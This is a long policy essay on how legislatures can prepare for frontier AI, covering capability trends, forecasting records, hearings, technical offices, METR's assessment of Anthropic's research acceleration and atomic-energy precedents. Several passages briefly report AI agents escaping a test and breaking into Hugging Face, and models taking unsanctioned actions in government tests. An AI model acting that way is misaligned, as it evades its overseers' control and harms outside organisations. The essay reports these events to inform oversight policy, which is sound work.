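# How legislators can prepare for powerful AI and weigh its harms against its benefits

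## What legislators are being asked to prepare for

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work people ordinarily do by thinking, such as answering questions, drafting documents, writing programs and proving theorems. Today's leading systems are general-purpose, meaning that a developer trains one large model on vast amounts of text and other data, and the same model can then draft a contract, find a fault in a program or plan an experiment. The most capable models at any given time are called frontier models, and most of the companies that build them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are American. The heads of these companies say that they may soon build systems more able than any human expert, and that this could bring great benefits or great harm. National legislatures have to decide how to respond, and how much to do before anyone knows whether this will happen.

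### Reasoning models, agents and what may follow them

Early chatbots answered immediately. Before answering, a reasoning model writes out its working, in which it splits the problem into smaller steps, tries more than one approach and compares the results. This is close to the definition in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a law firm's summary of the report that an international group of scientists writes for governments.

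An AI agent can take actions as well as answer questions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an agent as an AI that can make plans to reach a goal, carry out tasks with many steps and uncertain outcomes, and interact with its surroundings, all with little or no human oversight. In practice, an agent is a model connected to ordinary software. The model writes an instruction, such as a command to open a file or fetch a web page, and the software carries it out and returns the result. The model then reads the result and writes the next instruction. This repeats until the job is done or the budget runs out. An agent can also hand parts of the job to other agents.

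The debate about future AI uses two main terms. Transformative AI is AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost all intellectual work. Because the first term describes effects and the second describes ability, a superintelligent system could exist for some time before society changed much. Superintelligence has no agreed legal definition, which complicates Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal to ban it permanently.

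### What the systems can do in December 2026

Freelance work gives a clear measure of how fast AI has progressed. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought 240 finished projects from freelancers in fields such as architecture, video, product design and data analysis, along with the original briefs and files, and gave the same briefs to AI agents. The projects had taken people 28.9 hours on average, and their median price was $200. Human evaluators compared each agent's work with the professional's and judged whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of the projects.

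By July 2026 the record stood at 15.8%, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), a Dutch news report. In November Claude Fable 5.2 raised it to 41.3%. The next best scores in the table on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page are 21.3% for the company's own Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The record has doubled about four times in a little over a year.

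The 41% is a share of these projects, not of all remote work. The index leaves out manual work, conversation with clients and assignments that run for months. Welingelichte Kringen adds that agents do best at sound effects, logos, reports and gathering data. They do worst on work where many files must be consistent with each other, such as a 3D model of a house that must look right from every side. Researchers call this unevenness "jagged" ability.

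Other evidence points the same way and is just as uneven. As a trial, an Anthropic engineer asked Fable 5.2 to build a new operating system. Starting from an empty folder, the model directed more than a thousand subordinate agents for eight days and produced one that boots on a laptop, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models the regular tasks of their research group, Epoch AI, and marked the results as they would a colleague's. The best two models averaged 65%.

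Of the developments legislators are being asked to prepare for, the use of AI to do AI research matters most for how fast the others will move. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that its agents finished 46% of research tasks of that length without human help in October 2026, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Agents managed 79% on tasks that involved watching over a training run, but 25% on writing the software that serves models to users. Work that looked complete often contained mistakes that people had to correct.

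### Forecasts and their record

Informed people disagree widely about what comes next. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports forecasts that a standing panel made in April and May 2026, including forecasts about artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance of it happening before 2040. Superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting geopolitical events, gave a median date of 2047.

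The same panel also forecast how AI's impact by 2040 would compare with that of earlier technologies. On average, the experts gave a 24% chance that it would be on the level of agriculture and an 11% chance that it would be on the level above. Together, these forecasts imply about a one-in-three chance of transformative AI within fourteen years. A legislature would not ordinarily ignore odds like that just because the median forecast was later.

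Several people have scored past AI forecasts, which helps show how far to trust such numbers. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked 18 months of predictions, including his own. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers a single year. *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026), from the conservative opinion site Townhall, discusses a much older wrong prediction by the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton.

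| What forecasters predicted | Forecast | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, at the end of 2025 | 40% (survey median) | 40.7% | Epoch AI |
| Score on FrontierMath at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, August 2025) | 94% by September 2026 | Todd |
| AI solves an open problem in mathematics, such as one of the famous Millennium Prize problems | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | Hundreds of important open problems solved by October 2026 | Todd |
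| Longest software task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time, at the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (median expert, spring 2026) | 3.1 hours by May 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 | Todd |
| Computers replace radiologists | Within five years (Hinton, 2016) | Projections still show the profession growing | Townhall |

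Most mistaken forecasts of what AI can do have been too low. Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did so less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Reading the leaders' "six months" as six to eighteen months would have given a good forecast. One reason for the low forecasts is that forecasters treated early gains as rounding errors, although, as Todd points out, a rise from 2% to 4% is proportionally as large as one from 10% to 20%. A legislator who read in October 2025 that the best agent managed 2.5% of freelance projects could easily have decided that the subject could wait.

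By contrast, predictions about AI's effects on society tend to overestimate them. Hinton now gives two reasons for his mistake about radiologists. Hospitals performed more scans as scans became cheaper, so demand for people to interpret them did not fall. He had also based his idea of the job on one former student who only read images, while most radiologists do much else. Todd grants that AI has so far had no large effect on national output or employment. Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, concedes that people who predicted rapid technical progress were right, which he thinks makes the lack of the expected growth and job losses more puzzling.

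Townhall concludes that nobody should legislate on predictions when even Hinton can be so wrong about a field next to his own. The argument has some force against laws that assume mass unemployment by a given year, but it is weaker as a general rule. Declining to legislate also rests on a prediction that nothing very bad will happen first, and people who expected little from AI have a poor record. Job losses also depend on adoption, since a hospital has to buy a scan reader, trust it and rearrange its staff before any radiologist loses work. Other harms can happen without adoption, as when OpenAI's agents escaped a test in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share code. The slow spread of AI through the economy is therefore reassuring about jobs, but it is little reassurance about accidents like this one.

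Forecasters also change their expected dates for AGI. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who helped write the scenario *AI 2027*, moved theirs later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026, according to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026). A law tied to one forecaster's date would have needed two amendments in two years.

### Acting before the facts are in

Anticipatory regulation is when a state passes laws or builds institutions before a technology's main harms and benefits have appeared. The standard arguments for and against it both come from a dilemma named after David Collingridge, a British writer on technology. Early in a technology's life, its harms are hard to foresee, so legislators do not know what to forbid. Later the harms are plain, but by then companies, investors and users have built around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Ojanen,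 Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, suggest that the dilemma may be most apparent in AI.

Legislators also face the pacing problem, in which technology tends to change faster than the law that governs it because statutes take years to pass. The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% on the freelance index took place during a single US Congress. Passing laws faster would not by itself resolve the Collingridge dilemma, because legislators would still have to know what the laws should say.

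The risk of acting too late, one half of the dilemma, is unusually high for AI decisions that cannot be undone. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can download, copy and modify it, and legislators cannot recall the copies by passing a law later. Other decisions are easy to undo. A reporting duty that proves useless creates some paperwork until the legislature repeals it.

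A legislature can do more than pass laws that require or prohibit things. It can spend money, for example on government engineers who can test frontier models. It can investigate by calling witnesses and demanding documents, without having to agree on a bill. In September 2026, for example, the Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, demanded a classified briefing for all senators on frontier AI testing. It can authorize an agency to write detailed rules and update them as the technology changes. It also has a role in treaties. In the United States, the president negotiates treaties but can ratify them only if two-thirds of the senators voting consent.

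Legislators currently have no treaty on frontier AI to vote on. More than 20 countries signed a letter in September 2026 asking UN members to explore an international institution for AI, while the United States and China agreed only on a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents to each other, according to the Center for AI Safety's *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI*. President Donald Trump told the UN that the United States "totally rejects" any global scheme of control.

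### The political position at the end of 2026

In the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress from January, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House of Representatives and 56 to 44 in the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. In a September poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing "too fast".

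With these majorities, Democrats can investigate but cannot legislate alone. Ending debate on most bills in the Senate takes 60 votes, so they need at least four Republicans. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so they would need eleven Republican senators and about thirty Republicans in the House. Trump may well use the veto. He wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and he has preferred a voluntary accord, which the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chip maker Nvidia signed that month. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes the accord as mostly voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety, though the accord does not rule out later regulation.

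Both parties are divided on AI. *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*, in The Straits Times, reports that the outgoing Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, warned that emergency regulation would lose "the race to China", while fellow Republican Anna Paulina Luna called for a special session on AI. Among Democrats, Sanders wants a ban on superintelligence and a pause in advanced development, and others want safety reviews or mandatory reporting of catastrophic risks. Members of both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House, and leaders of both back tighter controls on chip exports in the year-end defence bill. The industry has shifted too. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged companies to improve their models more slowly, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed within hours.

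Much of the difficulty is institutional, because AI affects national security, jobs, energy and consumer protection, which fall under different committees. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next speaker, has not ruled out a select committee on AI, but Lau and colleagues note reports that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdictions. Senate Democrats re-elected Schumer as leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee. Congress has also not settled preemption, or whether a federal law should override the laws that states have been passing. The states may not wait for Congress, since Democrats will now hold 30 governorships.

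The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024. Its drafters meant it to be "future-proof", so it regulates uses and effects in broad terms that should still apply when techniques change. By 2025, under pressure from geopolitical competition, the European Commission was proposing to loosen the EU's digital rules in a package called the Digital Omnibus. When Ojanen and colleagues surveyed 29 European policymakers, researchers and other specialists in 2024, the panel agreed that the AI Act's durability would depend more on enforcement than on its scope or technical detail. Few of the respondents came from industry, so companies might answer differently. Britain is still debating whether to have an AI-specific law at all. At an event in Parliament on 7 September 2026, speakers called for licences for advanced AI, safeguards in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, and a statutory basis for the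 AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK needs regulation to tackle superintelligent AI, researchers, lawmakers say*).

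## Building the legislature's own knowledge

Legislators need to know what AI systems can do before they decide whether to require licences or audits. AI companies have been the main source of details about the technology and its risks, according to *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, an AP story published by KSL. Company leaders know more than anyone else, but they also have an interest in selling shares and in avoiding or shaping regulation. A committee therefore needs ways to check what they say, though each available method misses some things.

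### Hearings and briefings

Witnesses at a public congressional hearing testify by name, anyone can read the transcript, and lying to Congress is a crime. Hearings can also teach members quickly. At a June 2025 hearing of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, Nathaniel Moran asked about AI that automates AI research, and Jill Tokuda asked whether a state might lose control of its own systems, according to Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*. Moran now co-chairs the House's AI Safety and Innovation Caucus.

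Hearings are much worse at establishing whether an answer is true. Each House member usually gets five minutes for questions, and members spend them on different subjects. AP's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) describes a House Oversight roundtable in April 2026. One member worried about federal workers putting sensitive data into chatbots, another about pornographic fakes and a third about models that might block military action on moral grounds. Eric Burlison asked how congressional districts could attract AI firms. A witness can also decline to answer. In January 2026 Democrats asked Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, about federal use of Elon Musk's chatbot Grok, and he would not say whether he had recently discussed it with the president or the Justice Department (Lima-Strong 2026, *Transcript*).

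Most expert witnesses have a stake, critics as much as executives. Mark Beall, whom members questioned at both the 2025 hearing and the 2026 roundtable, runs government affairs for an advocacy group, the AI Policy Network. According to openparliament.ca, a witness told a Canadian Commons committee that halting the development of superintelligence mattered most. That is a policy proposal, and members still had to find out elsewhere how close superintelligence was. Committees should hear such people, but they also need witnesses who have examined a system or an incident themselves. In September 2026 the Senate heard from one such witness, Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models. METR had investigated the Hugging Face break-in, and its *Updates* page lists his written testimony on it.

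Lawmakers also have a stake in AI policy. In December 2025 House Democrats set up a five-member commission to prepare their AI policy. Truthout's *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party's AI Plan* cites an analysis of campaign records by The Lever, an investigative outlet, which found that the commission's members had received outsized support from AI-linked political funds, executives and investors. Members may not defer to their donors, but the donations are a good reason for such a commission to publish the evidence behind its advice.

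In a classified briefing, officials can discuss information that should not be published, such as unpatched software flaws or intelligence about another country's models. But the executive decides what to include, and members cannot show the material to outside experts who lack clearance or use it to persuade voters. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, took a middle course in November 2026, when he read MPs parts of a letter from the AI Security Institute. Its staff believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant harm' without new rules*. MPs heard this conclusion only because Burnham chose to share it, and they did not see the evidence behind it.

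### Technical offices that work for the legislature

Congress once had its own technical staff in the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which it created in 1972, when members had few ways to check the executive branch's technical claims. Committee chairs requested studies, and a board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, chose which to approve. Staff then consulted panels of scientists, companies and interest groups. In their reports, they set out several options and the likely consequences, and left the choice to Congress. The office published about 750 reports in 23 years.

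In 1994 Republicans won both chambers after promising to cut Congress's own budget. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) had 143 full-time staff and cost about $22 million a year, roughly 1% of what Congress spent on the legislative branch. Critics complained that its studies took too long. The election also removed its main customers, the committee chairs, who had all been Democrats. Few people with power had a reason to defend the office, and Congress ended its funding in 1995. Congress never repealed the 1972 act that created OTA, so it could reopen the office by funding it.

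The British and German offices have both lasted through several changes of government, perhaps because neither depends on the committee chairs of one party. Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology began in 1989, funded by charitable donations, and Parliament made it permanent in 2001. It is best known for four-page briefings, which outside experts review before publication. The German Bundestag contracts out its technology assessment office, known as TAB, to the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, which has run it since 1990. A group with one member from each parliamentary party chooses TAB's topics, usually by consensus.

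Such an office can tell a committee which claims conflict, what a test score means and what to ask next. It cannot see much inside a company, since it works mainly from published research and what people agree to tell it. Speed is another difficulty. The International AI Safety Report, which 30 countries back, was supposed to appear once a year. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, explained why an early update came out in October 2025. Since January, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from over 100 fields, had risen from about 5% to about 25%. A four-page note every three months could keep up with changes like this, but an OTA study that took a year or more would have been out of date when it was published.

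### Testing institutes and duties to report

Government testing institutes can run the models themselves, which parliamentary offices cannot. Legislators in other countries can also use their results. When the Democratic senator Ben Ray Luján asked for a Senate committee on AI in September 2026, he cited tests by Britain's AI Security Institute in which frontier models took unsanctioned actions involving real people and organizations (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*).

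The British institute, however, has no legal right to access the models. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* summarizes an inquiry by the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which found that the institute depends on voluntary cooperation. Companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them. The committee wants a separate regulator that could require independent checks. The American equivalent began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, inside the Commerce Department and without a statute of its own. In 2025 the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and changed its priorities. An institute created by the executive can change course without a vote in Congress.

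A duty to report does not depend on a company's goodwill. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice already impose some reporting duties on frontier developers. Legislators can use these reports to spot trends if companies count the same things, but companies do not yet do so. Anthropic calculates that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February 2026, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. "Leads" means that AI can do most of a task from a general instruction while people oversee it. OpenAI's figure of 46% is the share of tasks finished with no human help. A legislator cannot tell from these numbers which company has automated more of its research. Anthropic acknowledges that the industry has no standard method for measuring this, and a law could set one.

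### Employees who come forward

Reporting duties give legislators answers to questions they already knew to ask, but employees can also tell them about things nobody outside the company has thought of. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon left Anthropic with a public warning that it and its rivals were building systems they would not be able to control. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* quotes a policy adviser who thought it was the first time most politicians had heard from a researcher. The argument quickly shifted from the warning to Coxon himself, as Senator Ted Cruz and the White House adviser David Sacks shared posts questioning whether he had coordinated with campaign groups. He replied that the decision was his own. One employee's account can be partial or out of date, so a committee needs a way to check it in private first.

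Speaking out is also risky for employees. Former staff told the British inquiry that commercial pressure, contract terms and financial disincentives discourage people from raising concerns. In 2024 OpenAI dropped exit agreements under which former employees could lose shares they had already earned if they criticized the company.

American law protects whistleblowers industry by industry. Federal law bars a nuclear plant from firing an engineer who reports a safety problem, and a listed company from firing an employee who reports securities fraud. An engineer at an AI company who thinks a model is dangerous may have no such protection, because in many cases the company has broken no law by building it. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which a bipartisan group of senators led by Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would fill this gap. It would protect people who tell their employer,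 a federal agency or Congress about a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, even if the danger breaks no law. Someone who suffered retaliation could win reinstatement and double back pay, and a company could not use a contract to waive these rights. The bill would not protect a person who gave trade secrets to a newspaper. California's SB 53 already covers some of this ground, but mainly for employees whose work concerns the most serious risks.

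### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's 2026 study of Anthropic looked further inside a frontier developer than a hearing can. METR wanted to know whether AI was already speeding up the development of better AI, and by how much. Better AI could speed up the research that produces still better AI, with less and less human involvement. This is called recursive self-improvement, and a legislature would want to know about it early.

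Anthropic invited METR in, and the work ran from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR's list of what it saw, quoted by the commentator thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, included test scores for unreleased models, records of training efficiency and computing power, spending on AI agents, and surveys in which staff estimated how much AI helped them. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

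To measure the speed of progress, METR used a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single score. The score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After weighing its other evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

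METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty. If the causes simply add up, then without AI's help Anthropic would be moving about 1.2 times as fast as before, instead of twice as fast. Most of the help still came from AI assisting researchers rather than from AI working alone.

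Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures in informal polls. Users of the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and because one person's gain is not the whole company's. A programmer who writes code 12 times faster still has to wait for computers to run experiments. METR (2026) had already criticized Anthropic's February risk report for its use of a staff survey, citing the sample size and the framing of the questions. A committee that questioned one enthusiastic engineer might well have heard only the 12-fold estimate.

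A committee that relied on Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 would have erred the other way, by underestimating how close AI had come to doubling the company's research speed. The report's statement that the gain was large but fell short of doubling was defensible, but a private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that a factor above two was plausible. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions and notes METR's calculation that one leading indicator implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

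METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR could disclose the removals and whether its findings depended on them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic also removed the analysis of what might slow progress. Readers can see that METR found no sign of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months and was not confident of this, but they cannot examine its reasons.

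Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the missing material was commercially sensitive and would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would make the risks worse. This is a good argument against publishing the material, but a much weaker one against showing it to a legislature in confidence. Liam Byrne, who chairs the British committee that held the AI inquiry, asked for the full report on 27 November. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December.

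A House of Commons committee can order people in Britain to produce papers, but the House last fined anyone in 1666. Congress has stronger powers, and Democrats will control its subpoenas from 3 January 2027, according to *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026). thezvi urges Congress to demand the full report. A committee that obtained it would need staff who could interpret it and a secure place to keep it, since a leak would do the harm that McCandlish described. Attackers also target specialists such as METR, which reported two security incidents in 2026 but believes that nobody reached sensitive information.

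Academics, journalists and rival companies can find mistakes in public reports, but companies write those reports knowing that rivals will read them. Confidential reports can contain far more, but the few officials who read them may lack the expertise to spot errors. A legislature can require both a full confidential report and a public summary, and have an independent reader state publicly whether the summary is fair. METR did this for the August report, reading both versions and telling the public that the published one "overall understates" the acceleration, as KSL reported.

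METR's findings have limits. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. METR takes no payment from AI companies for its work, but they give it free access to models. Companies can give evaluators better terms. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, redactions rarely affected the conclusions. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, in October Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own risk staff, with only limited redactions and a right to publish without prior approval. These arrangements were all voluntary, so a company could decline to renew them.

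### Which committee does the work

Good information is of little use unless a committee is responsible for acting on it. In Congress, Luján and his fellow Democrat Ruben Gallego have each asked Senate leaders for a bipartisan select committee, a panel devoted to one subject. Luján argues that AI "does not fit neatly within a single policy lane" and that task forces and caucuses cannot build lasting expertise. His committee would hold hearings, recommend policy and coordinate the existing committees. Lau and colleagues note that the House's new caucus plans to assess AI accidents as they happen. However, it will rely on its members' contacts in industry and government, and a caucus cannot issue subpoenas.

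The incoming committee leaders who oppose a select committee want to protect their jurisdictions, but they also have better arguments. Earlier working groups and new committees on AI produced little beyond basic proposals and road maps. Select committees usually cannot send bills to the floor, so the existing committees, which know the statutes a new law would change, would still have to write it.

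Divided jurisdiction also has a drawback, as the Nvidia affair showed. In early December 2026 congressional investigators interviewed the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about how restricted chips had reached China. The House Intelligence Committee, which receives regular briefings on the subject, did not take part. Its senior Democrat, Jim Himes, blamed the committee's Republican chairman and warned that staying out might delay finding the truth. A select committee with its own staff and subpoena power, but no power over bills, would take the least authority from existing committee chairs while giving one group of members all the information.

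### What a small legislature could set up in a year

A small parliament does not need a testing laboratory. The sums below show why, and also how little a modest technical office costs.

| Body | Funding | What the money pays for |
|---|---|---|
| US Office of Technology Assessment, 1995 | About $22 million a year | 143 full-time staff and studies for committees |
| TAB, Germany | Roughly €2 million a year | Studies by a research institute under contract |
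| Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023, which became the AI Security Institute | £100 million to start | Specialists and computing power to test frontier models |
| METR, 2026 | About $71 million in commitments over six months | Tests, risk assessments and investigations of AI incidents |

OTA's 1995 budget was about $154,000 per employee, or about $330,000 in today's money. At that rate, an office of eight would cost roughly $2.6 million a year, close to what Germany has spent. Five of the eight could be technical staff, and the other three a lawyer, an editor and someone to run secure systems.

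In the first three months, the legislature could begin hiring and name a lead committee with members from the security, industry and employment committees. By the middle of the year, the office could publish its first quarterly note, starting from the International AI Safety Report and published tests. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, suggests that public bodies monitor, among other things, how long systems can work alone, which tools they can use and how reliable they are in each field. His proposal is untested, but it would be a sensible outline for the notes. To run its own tests, the country could seek an agreement with a larger institute. METR says it already provides technical help to the EU's AI Office, so there is a precedent for sharing expertise across borders.

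By the end of the year the legislature could pass a short law protecting employees who report a serious danger to the committee. The law would also require any developer selling its models in the country to give the committee, in confidence, the full version of the risk reports that it publishes elsewhere. A developer might refuse to comply or withdraw from a small market, so several small countries would do better to pass the same law together. Rules for handling secrets should come first, because a single leak could end the companies' cooperation. Winter and Bullock (2026) warn in *Radical Optionality* that recruiting scarce experts and setting up secure ways to share information take years, which is a reason to start with a small office now.

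The office will also need support after the next election, whichever party wins. Its board should have equal numbers from government and opposition, and any legislator should be able to ask it a question, whether or not they chair a committee. A fixed five-year budget would fund it through at least one election, even if the majority changes.

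## Precedents for acting early: atomic energy, gene splicing and embryo research

Legislatures have had to make decisions about new technologies before, with little idea where those technologies would lead. Congress passed its first atomic energy law in 1946, before any power station ran on uranium. Molecular biologists stopped some gene-splicing experiments in 1974, before anyone had fallen ill, and members of Congress then tried and failed to pass a law on gene splicing. In 1990 Britain's Parliament set a limit on embryo research that no laboratory could yet reach.

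These precedents are useful only if AI resembles the older technology in the ways that made the law work or fail. Four features matter most. Inspectors can count and withhold a scarce physical input, such as enriched uranium. When only a few organizations can develop a technology, a government can watch all of them. Agreement about the danger makes a rule easier to pass and more likely to be obeyed. If the harm can be undone, a legislature can wait and correct its mistakes. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a RAND study, compares AI with four earlier technologies using a similar list that omits reversibility.

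### Atomic energy: a state monopoly, then a private industry

Congress nearly passed a different atomic energy law. In October 1945 President Truman urged support for the May-Johnson bill, which War Department advisers had helped draft. The bill could have let military officers run the new atomic agency. The House committee allowed one day of public hearings. Scientists from the wartime bomb project, including Leo Szilard and Harold Urey, went to Washington to object, and they won a second day of hearings and the backing of groups such as the League of Women Voters, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. Truman withdrew his support.

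The Senate then created a special committee under Brien McMahon, a first-term Democrat. It met almost daily for five months, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center, and spent most of November and December 1945 learning physics. Its adviser, Edward Condon, had worked on the bomb and opposed the first bill, so the senators did not depend on the army for their facts. They still agreed that the United States should keep "the secret" of the bomb, TIME's *THE CONGRESS* reported, although scientists insisted that there was no secret. The scientists were right on this important point, because much of the basic physics was already public and other countries had uranium and capable engineers.

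General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, thought McMahon's bill weak on security and objected to the small role it gave the military, according to *The Manhattan Project*. Truman signed it on 1 August 1946. In the first section of the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946), the U.S. Congress admitted that the effects of civilian atomic energy "cannot now be determined" and that any law would need revising from time to time. Even so, it gave very strong powers to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission of five members. The commission owned all fissile material in the country and nearly all the plants that could make it. Nobody could build or run a device that used atomic energy without the commission's licence, except for research and medical treatment.

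The Act also gave Congress time to reconsider. Before licensing any civilian use, the commission had to report on its likely social, economic and international effects, and then wait until Congress had been in session for 90 days. A Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each chamber and at most five of each nine from one party, received every bill on the subject. It could issue subpoenas and hire its own experts, and the commission had to keep it "fully and currently informed". The committee was much stronger than the AI select committees that Luján and Gallego have proposed, because it could write the law as well as investigate.

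The secrecy rules were just as sweeping. All data on making weapons, producing fissile material or using it for power became "restricted" unless the commission released it. Anyone who passed on such data intending to injure the United States could be sentenced to death if a jury recommended it.

The monopoly kept bomb material out of private hands in the United States, but the secrecy did not keep the bomb from other countries. The Soviet Union tested one in 1949, with help from wartime spies, and Britain followed in 1952. Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* argues that excessive secrecy may even have accelerated the arms race. Secrecy had already backfired before the Act, when American physicists stopped publishing on fission during the war and Soviet physicists took the missing papers as confirmation that a bomb was possible. The rules also damaged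 relations with Britain and were used against critics. Investigators accused members of a scientists' federation of communist sympathies, and lawyers for the accused often could not see the evidence because it was classified.

The Act also had an economic cost, since electricity companies could not get the technical data they needed to design reactors. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946* (Walker, 2000), by the nuclear regulator's official historian, suggests this cost was modest. Forecasts in the early 1950s showed no urgent need for nuclear electricity, and Congress opened the industry to private firms in 1954 mostly because it feared losing the lead to Britain and the Soviet Union. One commissioner had warned in 1953 of a "nuclear power race", much as today's opponents of AI regulation warn of a race with China.

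The 1954 Act made the commission responsible for building weapons, promoting nuclear power and protecting the public from it, and these duties soon conflicted. In 1956 a group of electricity companies led by Detroit Edison applied to build an advanced reactor within thirty miles of Detroit and Toledo. The commission's expert committee on reactor safety found too little information to be sure that the reactor could run there without endangering the public. The commissioners approved construction by three votes to one, on condition that the group settled the safety questions before starting the reactor. They refused to give the governor of Michigan the experts' report, and offered it to the Joint Committee only if members kept it confidential. The reactor partially melted down in 1966, but nobody was hurt.

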